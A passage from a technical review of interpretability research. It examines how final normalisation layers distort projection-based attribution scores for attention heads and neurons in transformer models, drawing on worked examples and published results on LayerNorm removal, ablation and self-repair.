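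Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, met the same fact as a problem for explaining predictions. They wanted each input's share of a prediction to add up to the whole, and the method they examined multiplies each input by its gradient, which is the kind of slope derived here. They proved that passing through LayerNorm multiplies the sum of the shares by

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]},$$

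where ε is the tiny constant under the square root. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. Their remedy is to treat the scale as a constant while computing the gradient, which restores the sum. In other words, they freeze the scale on purpose.

Edin and colleagues do the same, but because they want to know what matters when several components change together. They think ordinary gradients understate a component's importance because the others grow to compensate for it. They tested their method with and without the freeze on five language models and six text classification datasets, scoring input tokens and measuring how far the prediction fell when the top tokens were removed. Dropping the freeze made the result worse in 22 of the 30 cases, made no difference in 2 and improved it in 6. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reduced the measure from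 0.69 to 0.36 for the smallest Llama model. For the larger of the two Qwen models, it never made the result worse.

The error formula suggests why freezing can suit joint removal. It holds for a group of heads as well as for one, with *P* as the group's total score. As the group comes to account for most of the readout, *L* − *P* shrinks towards zero, so even a large change in scale does little harm. A single small head has almost all of *L* outside it. (The experiment isn't a direct test of this, since it scored tokens and froze the normalisation in every layer.)

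### Two different linear approximations

Papers often justify the projection score by saying that normalisation is close to linear. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits into a head's direct part and the part that passes through later layers. It omits LayerNorm for simplicity, on the grounds that a first-order approximation works well. But a first-order approximation usually means the slope, including its second term. Freezing the scale drops that term, which gives a different linear map. The two maps agree on the direct part only if the head output is at right angles to the stream or the readout is zero.

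The gradient shows the difference geometrically. For RMSNorm it is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{S}\bigl(t - (t\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r\bigr),$$

where $\hat r$ is the stream scaled to length 1. This is the task direction with its component along the stream taken out. The slope is the dot product of the head output with this vector, whereas the frozen-scale score is the dot product with *t*/*S*. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the LayerNorm version, which also removes the mean, and argues that taking out these components barely changes the length of the direction. It therefore approximates the gradient by rescaling the original direction. That is reasonable for estimating how large a gradient is. But a small change in length can go with a sizeable change in angle, and the angle decides which heads score well.

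Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) are more explicit about the substitution in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. Their method looks for heads that find an answer in a long document when the answer isn't a word-for-word copy of the relevant passage. They start from the first-order approximation and replace its matrix of derivatives with the identity. They say the matrix acts nearly as a simple rescaling for each generated token. By the formula above, it does so in every direction except that of the stream itself. This exception matters more when the answer's direction is more closely aligned with the stream, as it is when the answer has a high logit.

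The approximation was checked with a tuned lens, a linear map trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output. In Gemma-3-27B, the top heads stayed in the same late layers. This gives some support for the layers identified, but the lens applies the same matrix to every text at a given layer, so it can't reproduce a correction that depends on the current residual stream.

### Does normalisation preserve comparisons between heads?

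Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the final normalisation changes the size of the scores, but argue that it doesn't change the ranking of heads within a single step of generation. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), who proposed the influence score described earlier, make a similar claim about one factor in that score, the head's share of its layer's output. They argue that normalisation affects all contributions within an example to a similar degree.

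A two-head example puts these claims to the test. Let the stream be (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4), with one term from each head, let the direction be (1, 0), and again let the scale be the length, here 5. The readout is 0.6. The first head has a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0. Their slopes are

$$0.6 - 0.6\times\tfrac{9}{25} = 0.384 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 - 0.6\times\tfrac{16}{25} = -0.384.$$

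| Change | Exact change in readout | Predicted by the score | Predicted by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first head | +0.232 | +0.6 | +0.384 |
| Remove the first head | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.384 |
| Invert the first head | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.768 |
| Double the second head | −0.249 | 0 | −0.384 |
| Remove the second head | +0.4 | 0 | +0.384 |
| Invert the second head | 0 | 0 | +0.768 |
| Double both heads | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

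Dividing both scores by 5 can't change their order, so the claim holds for frozen-scale scores, but it fails for the effects of rescaling a head. Going by the scores, someone who wants to raise the readout would double the first head and ignore the second. Removing the second head raises the readout by 0.4, while doubling the first raises it by only 0.232. The second head writes nothing along the direction, but it makes up most of the stream's length, so dividing by that length shrinks the first head's contribution to the readout.

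Ranking heads by removal effect can also give a different order from ranking them by score, because the scale *S* before the change is the same for every head, but the scale *S′* after it depends on which head is removed. The earlier head with a score of 0.5 has a direct effect of 0.21 on the logit of "Italy". Another head, with a score of 0.4, has a direct effect of 0.4 because its removal leaves the scale unchanged, so it has the larger effect despite its lower score.

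The claim by Bouger and colleagues is about the share, and dividing the whole stream and all its parts by one number does leave the shares unchanged. Their share compares each output with the total, using sums of absolute values. In the two-head example, it is 3/7 for the first head and 4/7 for the second. But the influence score multiplies the share by the projection, so the second head still gets zero, even though removing it would raise the readout.

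Even for frozen scores, the claim holds only under two conditions. First, the direction must already include the learned weights γ, because they differ from one entry to the next and omitting them can reorder the heads. Second, the comparison must stay within one step. Gema and colleagues average projections over many steps and documents without dividing by the scale, so steps where the residual stream has a large norm count for more than they do in logits. Suppose one head projects 10 onto the direction in a step where the scale is 10 and 0 in a step where the scale is 1, while a second head projects 0 and 5 in the same steps. The first head has the higher average projection, 5 against 2.5, but the second has the higher average in logits, 2.5 against 0.5. Whether such reversals are common depends on how much the scale varies from step to step.

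The table also shows that the slope is not always more accurate than the score. It is nearly right about removing the second head and right about doubling both, but wrong about removing the first, where the frozen scale is exact because *L* = *P*. The frozen scale is also exact for inverting either head, since that leaves the length of this stream unchanged. The slope is reliable when the head is small compared with the stream and the change in gain is modest. Both approximations fail for large gains because they predict unlimited growth, while the readout in this example can never exceed 1, however large the gain on the first head. Tripling that head adds 0.314 to the readout, but the score predicts an increase of 1.2.

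### Averaging the direction along a path

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to account for large changes while keeping contributions that add up. It studies VideoMamba, a video classifier built as a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating a running state instead of using attention. VideoMamba's blocks still add their outputs to a residual stream, which the classifier reads through a final normalisation, so the same formulas apply.

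The obvious direction for a class is its row in the classifier's weight matrix, the counterpart of an unembedding vector. Projections onto this row add up to the class's logit. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that the logit is sensitive to a different direction, the gradient, because projecting onto the row also counts contributions that only lengthen the stream. The gradient leaves out the row's component along the stream, which was 32–44% of the row in their measurements. If these are shares of length, the gradient keeps 90–95% of the row's length, which fits the argument in *Observable Propagation*, but it points 19–26 degrees away from the row.

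A single gradient at the final stream isn't enough either, because the blocks move the stream a long way. The median block displaced it by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the straight line along which each block moves the stream. If block *l* adds the vector $m^l$ to the stream $r^{l-1}$, its direction is

$$\bar g^{\,l} = \int_0^1 \nabla L\bigl(r^{l-1} + z\,m^l\bigr)\,dz,$$

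and its contribution is exactly the change it makes to the normalised readout:

$$\bar g^{\,l}\cdot m^l = L(r^l) - L(r^{l-1}).$$

Adding these up over the blocks cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final readout minus the initial one. Approximating the integral with 16 points per block gave a sum that was correct to within about one part in a million. All the vectors come from the original run, so the method doesn't require running the model again. The averaged direction and the final gradient are almost parallel at the last block, with a cosine of 0.9997, and less closely aligned at the first, where the cosine is 0.938.

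To compare directions, Trędowicz and colleagues ranked regions of each video by their contributions, then restored or deleted the top regions first and measured how quickly the prediction rose or fell. On Kinetics-400, the combined measure was 0.414 with the classifier row, 0.439 with the final gradient and 0.452 with the averaged gradient. On Something-Something v2, the figures were 0.373, 0.384 and 0.390. The improvement on this measure is consistent but modest, and the classifier row did as well as the averaged gradient at ranking whole frames on Something-Something v2. The experiment didn't test attention heads or language.

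The averaged direction can also mispredict the effect of removing a head, because it measures what a block changed when it wrote to the stream, before later blocks had added anything. In the two-head example, if the first head writes first, the second moves the stream from (3, 0) to (3, 4). The readout falls from 1 to 0.6, so the second head's contribution is −0.4, which matches its direct effect. If the second head writes first, its contribution is 0, since the readout of (0, 4) is 0. Removing it from the finished stream would raise the readout by 0.4 in either case. The averaged contribution is guaranteed to equal the direct effect only for the last block.

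Computing one head's direct effect exactly requires only its score, the dot product *r*·*o* and the length of *o*. The last two give the new scale at any gain. The calculation takes very little compute once the outputs are saved, so saving compute is a weak reason to freeze the scale. The advantage of freezing it is that the scores add up to the readout. In the two-head example, the exact direct effects are 0.6 and −0.4, which total 0.2, while the readout is 0.6.

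### Zero, mean and other baselines

A gain of 0 replaces the head output with zero. Other kinds of ablation put in some vector *b*, so the stream becomes *r* − *o* + *b*. If $P_b$ is the score of *b* at the original scale, the frozen prediction is $P_b - P$ and the exact change is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,(P_b-P).$$

With mean ablation, *b* is the head's average output. Suppose head X scores 0.5 on a prompt and its average output scores 0.4, while head Y scores 0.3 and its average output scores 0. The predicted loss is 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y under zero ablation, but 0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y under mean ablation, which reverses their order. The ordinary projection score predicts the effect of zero ablation. Nur'aini and colleagues used a variant that projects an estimate of the head's departure from its average, which is closer to a prediction for mean ablation.

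Averaged over prompts, this difference can disappear or equal the whole zero-ablation prediction. If the direction is the same for every prompt and the mean output is taken over those same prompts, the deviations from that mean sum to zero. The average prediction for mean ablation, before dividing by each prompt's scale, is then zero for every head, however important. If the direction changes with the right answer, mean ablation predicts an average effect only for heads whose output also changes. If the prompts are split evenly between two answers and the contrast is reversed on half of them, the direction averages to zero. The constant part of a head's output then cancels, so zero and mean ablation have the same average prediction.

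The exact effects can still differ, because the two ablations leave streams of different lengths. Mean ablation changes the scale less if most of a head's alignment with the stream is in its average output, which mean ablation keeps. Suppose that for head X the logit is 15 and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.02 under zero ablation and 1.004 under mean ablation. Zero ablation then lowers the logit by 0.21, compared with a predicted 0.5, and mean ablation lowers it by 0.04, compared with a predicted 0.1.

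With resample ablation, *b* comes from another text. Rushing and Nanda expect an output from an unrelated text to score near zero for the current answer, so the frozen prediction is close to the one for zero ablation, but the new vector restores some of the length. They found that zero ablation disturbed the scale more than the alternatives for some heads but not for others. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation. Freezing the final scale makes the score exact for the direct part of the change, but only because it leaves out the rescaling that the model would perform.

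## Numerical tests against the exact direct effect

The error from freezing the scale depends on how much a head changes the length of the stream and on how large the readout is, so its typical size can't be derived from algebra alone. Baroni and colleagues measured it for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. On average, the projection score differed from the exact direct effect by about half the size of that effect.

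### The test on GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, after filtering out sequences with certain unusual characters. They looked at the logit of the token that actually came next. For each head, they calculated both the projection score and the exact direct effect. To compare the two, they used the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), which is the average size of the error divided by the average size of the direct effect:

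$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert \text{score}_i - \text{direct effect}_i\rvert}{\sum_i \lvert \text{direct effect}_i\rvert}\times 100\%.$$

They repeated the test on two altered copies of the model:

| Model | NMAE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

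The error must be zero when a model divides by a constant, because removing a head from the stream can't change the divisor and the score therefore equals the direct effect. That row is mainly a check on the code. The middle row matters because removing LayerNorm requires fine-tuning, which might have reduced the error by itself. It evidently didn't, but whether it increased the error is less clear because the two intervals overlap a lot.

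Both intervals are wide for a test with about half a million token positions, which suggests that the error varies a great deal between heads or between texts.

The 49% also applies to single logits, where the error tends to be largest, and Baroni and colleagues don't mention centring them first. Most of the error would cancel in a difference between two answers, as with "Italy" and "Spain" earlier, so 49% shouldn't be taken as the typical error for a score on such a difference.

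### What the average leaves out

Very different sets of scores can have the same NMAE. Here are three invented heads and three ways of getting their scores wrong, each with an error of exactly 50%:

| Head | Exact direct effect | Every score 50% too high | Scores in the wrong order | One score wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

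Scores that are all 50% too high would still identify the most important head, but scores in the wrong order could badly mislead someone looking for it. Baroni and colleagues don't report which kind of error occurs in GPT-2. Their paper and its appendices don't include a comparison of rankings, a breakdown of the error by layer or a test on logit differences. In a blog post about the work, they chart the error for each head but don't discuss which heads or layers have the largest errors.

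Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect, which is why they divided one average by another instead of averaging the error ratio over samples. So the simplest correction, multiplying every score by the same factor, wouldn't fix the problem.

This leaves open the claim by Gema and colleagues that normalisation preserves the ranking of heads within one step of generation. The two-head example above shows that the claim can fail, but not how often. Anyone with the saved head outputs from GPT-2 could measure this by ranking the heads with and without normalisation, and could use the same data to measure the error on logit differences.

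### The greater-than study

An earlier comparison on the same model was more reassuring. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. They multiplied a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see what it contributes, which gives one projection for each possible end year. This ignores the final normalisation and could be misleading, so they checked the projections against direct effects.

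This check used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's contribution along one chosen route. It replaced what the component sends directly to the logits with what it would send if the start year ended in 01, and left everything else in the model unchanged. The resulting change in the logits, with the normalisation scale recomputed, is the component's direct effect relative to the 01 prompt.

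Hanna and colleagues made this comparison for the three most important neurons in the MLP of the second-to-last layer. They drew heatmaps with the start year on one axis and the end year on the other. The heatmaps from the two methods looked essentially the same except in magnitude. The sum over the top ten neurons also matched, and patching all ten at once gave the same picture as adding their separate effects. They report that direct effects also reproduce their results for attention heads and whole MLPs, but they show comparison heatmaps only for neurons. They compared the patterns by eye and gave no error figure.

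### How both results can hold

A large average error is compatible with nearly identical heatmaps. Write ρ for the ratio *S*/*S′* of the old scale to the new one. Rearranging the error formula gives the direct effect of removing a component on the logit of token *w*:

$$\text{direct effect}_w = \rho\,P_w - (\rho-1)\,L_w.$$

For one component on one prompt, ρ is the same for every token. The scores all scale by the same factor, and then each loses a small fraction of the token's existing logit. If the candidate tokens have similar logits, this subtraction lowers or raises all the scores by about the same amount, so the differences between them barely change.

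Suppose the start year is 32, the logit of "40" is 15 and the logit of "20" is 12. A neuron scores 0.5 for "40" and −0.5 for "20", and removing it gives ρ = 1.02. Its direct effects on the two logits are 0.21 and −0.75. The NMAE over these two logits is 56%, slightly worse than the average for GPT-2's heads. But the gap between "40" and "20" is 1 in the scores and 0.96 in the direct effects, a difference of about 4%.

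Differences in method probably contribute too. Hanna and colleagues describe multiplying outputs by the unembedding matrix without dividing by the normalisation scale, so the magnitudes would have differed even if the scale had stayed constant. They also replaced each neuron's output with its output on a similar prompt, which is likely to change the length of the stream less than deleting the output would. Hanna and colleagues chose the neurons most important to the task, while Baroni and colleagues averaged over every head on ordinary text. Many heads presumably contribute little to predicting the next token in a given sentence, so when such a head changes the length of the stream, the resulting error can easily be larger than its score.

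Neurons write smaller vectors than heads, but this hardly changes the error as a share of the effect. Making an output ten times shorter makes its score ten times smaller and, for small outputs, makes its effect on the scale roughly ten times smaller too.

The greater-than result therefore supports using projections to see which tokens a component promotes over others. It gives much weaker support for ranking heads by their effect on a single logit, because ρ differs between heads and the shifts no longer match.

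### Removing LayerNorm layer by layer

Baroni and colleagues produced the model with zero error by replacing the scale *s* in every GPT-2 LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens, which makes LayerNorm linear. This is more drastic than freezing the scale in a projection score, which keeps each token's own value and fixes it only while a head changes.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, was the first to do this with GPT-2 Small. Replacing the scale with a constant everywhere at once broke the model, even though the scale varies little between most tokens. The main exceptions are the first token of a text and the end-of-text marker. Further training couldn't repair the model, and its loss either stayed far above 20, compared with a normal value of about 3, or became NaN. Removing one LayerNorm at a time, with a little training after each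 removal, gave the other weights time to adapt.

Baroni and colleagues shortened the schedule and extended it to larger models. For GPT-2 Small it goes as follows, with each training step covering about half a million tokens:

1. Train normally for 20 steps.
2. Remove the LayerNorm before each MLP, from the first layer to the last, one every two steps.
3. Do the same for the LayerNorm that feeds the queries and keys, again one every two steps.
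4. Remove the LayerNorm that feeds the values, one every three steps. (In the original model, queries, keys and values share one LayerNorm, but treating the values separately makes training more stable.)
5. Remove the final LayerNorm at step 104, then keep training until step 300.

They also added a penalty when the scale at the end of the network differs between token positions. Without LayerNorm, a position whose residual stream has an unusually large norm can cause a sudden jump in the gradients and make training fail. The whole process took 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

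Making the projection score exact requires removing only the final LayerNorm, because it is the only one between the finished stream and the logits. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) reports that it is also the hardest to remove. The paper's method gradually removes many normalisation layers together. Each layer outputs a mixture of the normalised vector and a fixed rescaling, and a shared weight gradually shifts the mixture towards the fixed rescaling. The paper's preferred models keep the final normalisation, so their projection scores are still inexact.

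Without the final normalisation, scaling up the residual stream provably reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, so training tends to keep increasing the logits. In small models trained on children's stories, logits did grow rapidly. A penalty that kept the stream's norm near a fixed value largely stopped this growth. With the penalty, models with all normalisation removed had a loss only 0.8% to 1.8% higher than ordinary models.

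### What removal costs, and why the control matters

The usual measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Lower is better. Baroni and colleagues compared each LayerNorm-free model with the original and with a control that had the same number of training steps and the same learning rates but kept its LayerNorm. The training text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the first three columns of figures are for unseen text from the same collection:

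| Model | Original | Control | LayerNorm removed | Cost against control | Same cost on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The control shows that the extra training on OpenWebText improved all four models' predictions of that dataset, and that removing LayerNorm reversed part of the improvement. Comparing the models without LayerNorm only with the originals therefore makes the removal look beneficial. On the filtered Pile, the same comparison exaggerates the harm. GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm has a loss 0.081 higher than the original, but the control accounts for 0.073 of this.

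The remaining increase in loss is small. An increase of 0.067 means that the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on (geometric) average. Training for longer didn't close the gap. The control trained without the penalty on uneven scales, so the increase includes any effect of that penalty.

Removing LayerNorm can also cause rare but extremely large losses. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median losses were close. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the difference. They contained characters, such as tabs, that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, and the loss on individual tokens reached the millions. Replacing LayerNorm with a constant divisor removes a limit on the size of the logits, because LayerNorm always gives the final stream about the same length before it reaches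 the unembedding matrix.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports an even smaller rise, 0.0087, after removing all 25 LayerNorms from a modified model about the size of GPT-2 Small. But the baseline is the model before removal, which hadn't had the extra 5,000 training steps, so the rise caused by the removal itself may be larger.

### Can the altered model stand in for the original?

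Heimersheim proposed the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 as a simpler model for interpretability research, but acknowledged that it was unknown whether findings would carry over to the original. He also took the ease of removing LayerNorm as evidence that treating it as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The 49% error is a reason to be cautious about that inference. A model can learn to work without a mechanism it currently uses, and the unaltered GPT-2 fails completely when all its LayerNorm scales are replaced with constants.

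GPT-2's "confidence neurons" lose their effect when LayerNorm is removed. These neurons in the last MLP write long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so their projection scores for one token over another are tiny. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the model's logits, making its predictions less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top three confidence neurons with their averages. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons keep much the same weights, but ablating them does nothing, so someone who studied only that model would conclude that they are useless.

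Removing LayerNorm also changes attention. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to several times its length at other positions, and 55% of heads give that token at least 30% of their attention. Without LayerNorm, the extra length disappears and the share of such heads falls to 45%. Some heads must therefore be gathering different content from the text, which can change their outputs and scores.

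The altered models can also be overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew. The pressure towards larger logits that Kanavalau and colleagues describe may be part of the reason, since Baroni and colleagues' penalty discourages differences between positions but not growth that all positions share. In GPT-2 XL, though, the control was even more confident than the model without LayerNorm, so fine-tuning alone can have this effect.

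In the first version of their paper, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they conclude only that these particular models can perform comparably without it. They also started on the Pythia models but ran out of time. Somani used the modified model to prove facts about a small circuit, and says that the proofs don't apply to the original model.

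Comparing each head's exact direct effect in both models would directly test whether the altered model can replace the original. Baroni and colleagues report only the error within each model, so it remains unclear whether the same heads rank highest in both. Until someone makes that comparison, a researcher who wants to know what a head does in the original GPT-2 should compute its direct effect there, which takes little extra work.

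The altered model is more useful for studying several heads at once because their direct effects add up exactly, as in the model without normalisation described earlier. Their total effects may not add up, because the later layers still contain attention and MLPs.

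## What ablating heads shows about later layers

Ablating a head can also change the outputs of later heads and MLPs, so it measures the head's total effect, which can differ a lot from its projection score. For example, a head may score 0.5 on the right answer, but removing it may lower that answer's logit by only 0.2 because later layers add back the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

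In 2024, Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair as the actual change in a logit minus the change in the ablated head's score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{score}.$$

In the example, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The scores use the frozen scale, so self-repair includes whatever the final normalisation restores as well as the responses of later heads and MLPs. Self-repair can also be negative for a head with a positive score, which means that later components added to the loss when the head was ablated.

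Their main test ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of the Pile. After centring the logits, they recorded each head's score on the correct next token, replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, and recorded how far that token's logit moved. Without self-repair, the logit would fall on average by roughly the head's average score, but for many heads it fell by less. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalisation could have compensated because Pythia has no later component. The same happened in many of the later layers of other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

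Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted the score against the change in logit for four handpicked heads in Pythia-410M, on 5,000 tokens each. Two show self-repair on average, but the compensation on a given token can range from almost nothing to more than the score. When it exceeds the score, removing the head raises the correct answer's logit. The other two heads show no clear relation between score and effect, even though one of them often has a high score. So no simple rule, such as cutting every late head's score by 70%, would turn scores into total effects.

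To see how much of the self-repair comes from normalisation, they added up the changes in the scores of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest to the final scale. On the 2% of tokens where each head scored highest, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's score across many layers. The figure is rough. A few extreme ratios can dominate such an average, so they limited each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%. As they acknowledge, an average of 30% could then mean that normalisation restores 30% of the score on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the score, which is a different quantity. If a head scores 1 and ablating it lowers the model's output along the task direction by 0.4, the self-repair is 0.6, and a contribution of 0.3 from normalisation is 30% of the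 score but half of the self-repair.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Normalisation amplifies the remaining logits when the ratio of the old scale to the new one is above 1. For head L11H2 of Pythia-160M (head 2 in layer 11, counting from zero), which Rushing and Nanda picked as a good illustration, the ratio was above 1 on these shares of its top 2% of tokens:

| Ablation | Tokens with a ratio above 1 |
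|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's score was positive. The scale formula allows this sign reversal.

MLP neurons account for some of the rest. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda looked for this effect in the last MLP of Pythia-160M while ablating a head just before it. On the tokens where that MLP compensated most, the neuron that contributed most to the compensation usually had a negative score in the original run and a less negative one after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of one late head's score in over 40%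 of cases.

These percentages probably overstate how concentrated self-repair is, because the largest of 11,008 changes on each token is bound to be sizeable. An estimated 40% of the neurons in the layer change at least a little, and most of those changes cancel out. The neurons that change most also vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

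### Erasure in a four-layer model

Attention heads can remove earlier outputs too. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track how much of a head output *b* is still present in a later stream *a*, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

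which is 1 if *a* contains exactly one copy of *b* along its direction, and 0 if it contains none. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio for L0H2, a head in the first layer, rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. After the attention heads of the third layer, it dropped to 0.12.

Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. This could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that supplies these six heads with their value vectors, without changing the main stream. The ratio after the third layer was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the researchers conclude that around 85% of the erasure depends on the six heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

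Projection scores can mispredict the effect of ablating a head whose output later heads erase. Suppose an early head scores +2 for an answer and the later heads that erase its output score −1.8 between them. The scores correctly add up to 0.2, but they make it look as if the early head strongly promotes the answer and the later heads strongly suppress it. Ablating the early head leaves the later heads nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of the predicted 2. Ablating the later heads leaves the early head's output in the stream, so the logit rises by 1.8, as predicted.

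Janiak and colleagues measured the cancellation in GELU-4L by taking the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples and scoring L0H2 on the difference between them. They also scored the part of the erasing heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

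One of Janiak and colleagues' misleading prompts is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and L0H2 has a substantial score in favour of "bottom". That score seems to depend little on the prompt, because it stayed about the same when they fed the head activations from 300 unrelated texts instead. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under the same treatment, as one would expect if those heads were using the prompt.

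They conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to the prediction. The swap shows that the head's push towards "bottom" has nothing to do with cupboards. It doesn't prove their conclusion by itself, since a head could push towards "bottom" on every text and still contribute directly, but the erasure measurements show that most of such a push disappears before the output. They also built the prompts around words whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often. They advise averaging scores over prompts with different right answers, which cancels constant pushes, and checking the scores with activation patching.

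### Opposition that was already there

An eraser counteracts an earlier head while that head is active and stops when the head is ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of what earlier studies described as self-repair is of this kind, although the term "self-repair" suggests a reserve that switches on after damage.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on its partner. Write λ for the position on this path, with 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the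 partner's value. At each step they measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the verdict. (The components were single neurons or single directions within a head or MLP.) If *r* is a reserve, its contribution should stay flat until the signal is lost and then jump. If it reacts in proportion to the signal, the contribution should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

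A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component counteracts the core, in which case they call it a counterweight.

The lines fitted well. When fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, they predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might fit equally well, and that the response levels off beyond λ = −1. Of 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere, because they had selected components that write words related to truth and falsity. On sentences about two names in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

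Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Two differences between the experiments should help explain the gap. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between two groups of logits, where most of the rescaling cancels. They also replaced the neuron's value with the one it takes on a similar statement, which may not shorten the stream as much as removing a head does.

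Their scale also shows why zero ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 3 gives λ = −1, and setting it to zero gives λ = −4. Zero ablation here inverts the information about truth instead of only removing it, and it moves the neuron three units past its value on the false statement, well outside the range where the linear approximation holds. Mean ablation lands near λ = 0 on average, though not for every pair.

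### Compensation in small and large models

If the scores of the removed heads predict one loss and the model suffers another, it should be possible to account for the gap. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, do this for prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary". Some heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit relative to "John". Others, called copy-suppression heads, attend to a name that the model is about to predict and push it back down. After zeroing a set of the first type, the actual loss is

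$$\text{loss} = D - R - B - N.$$

*D* is the summed score of the removed heads, the loss that the projection score predicts. *R* is the reduction in suppression by the copy-suppression heads, *B* is the net change in the scores of all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the remainder due to the final normalisation. The equation holds by construction, so only the sizes of the terms are informative.

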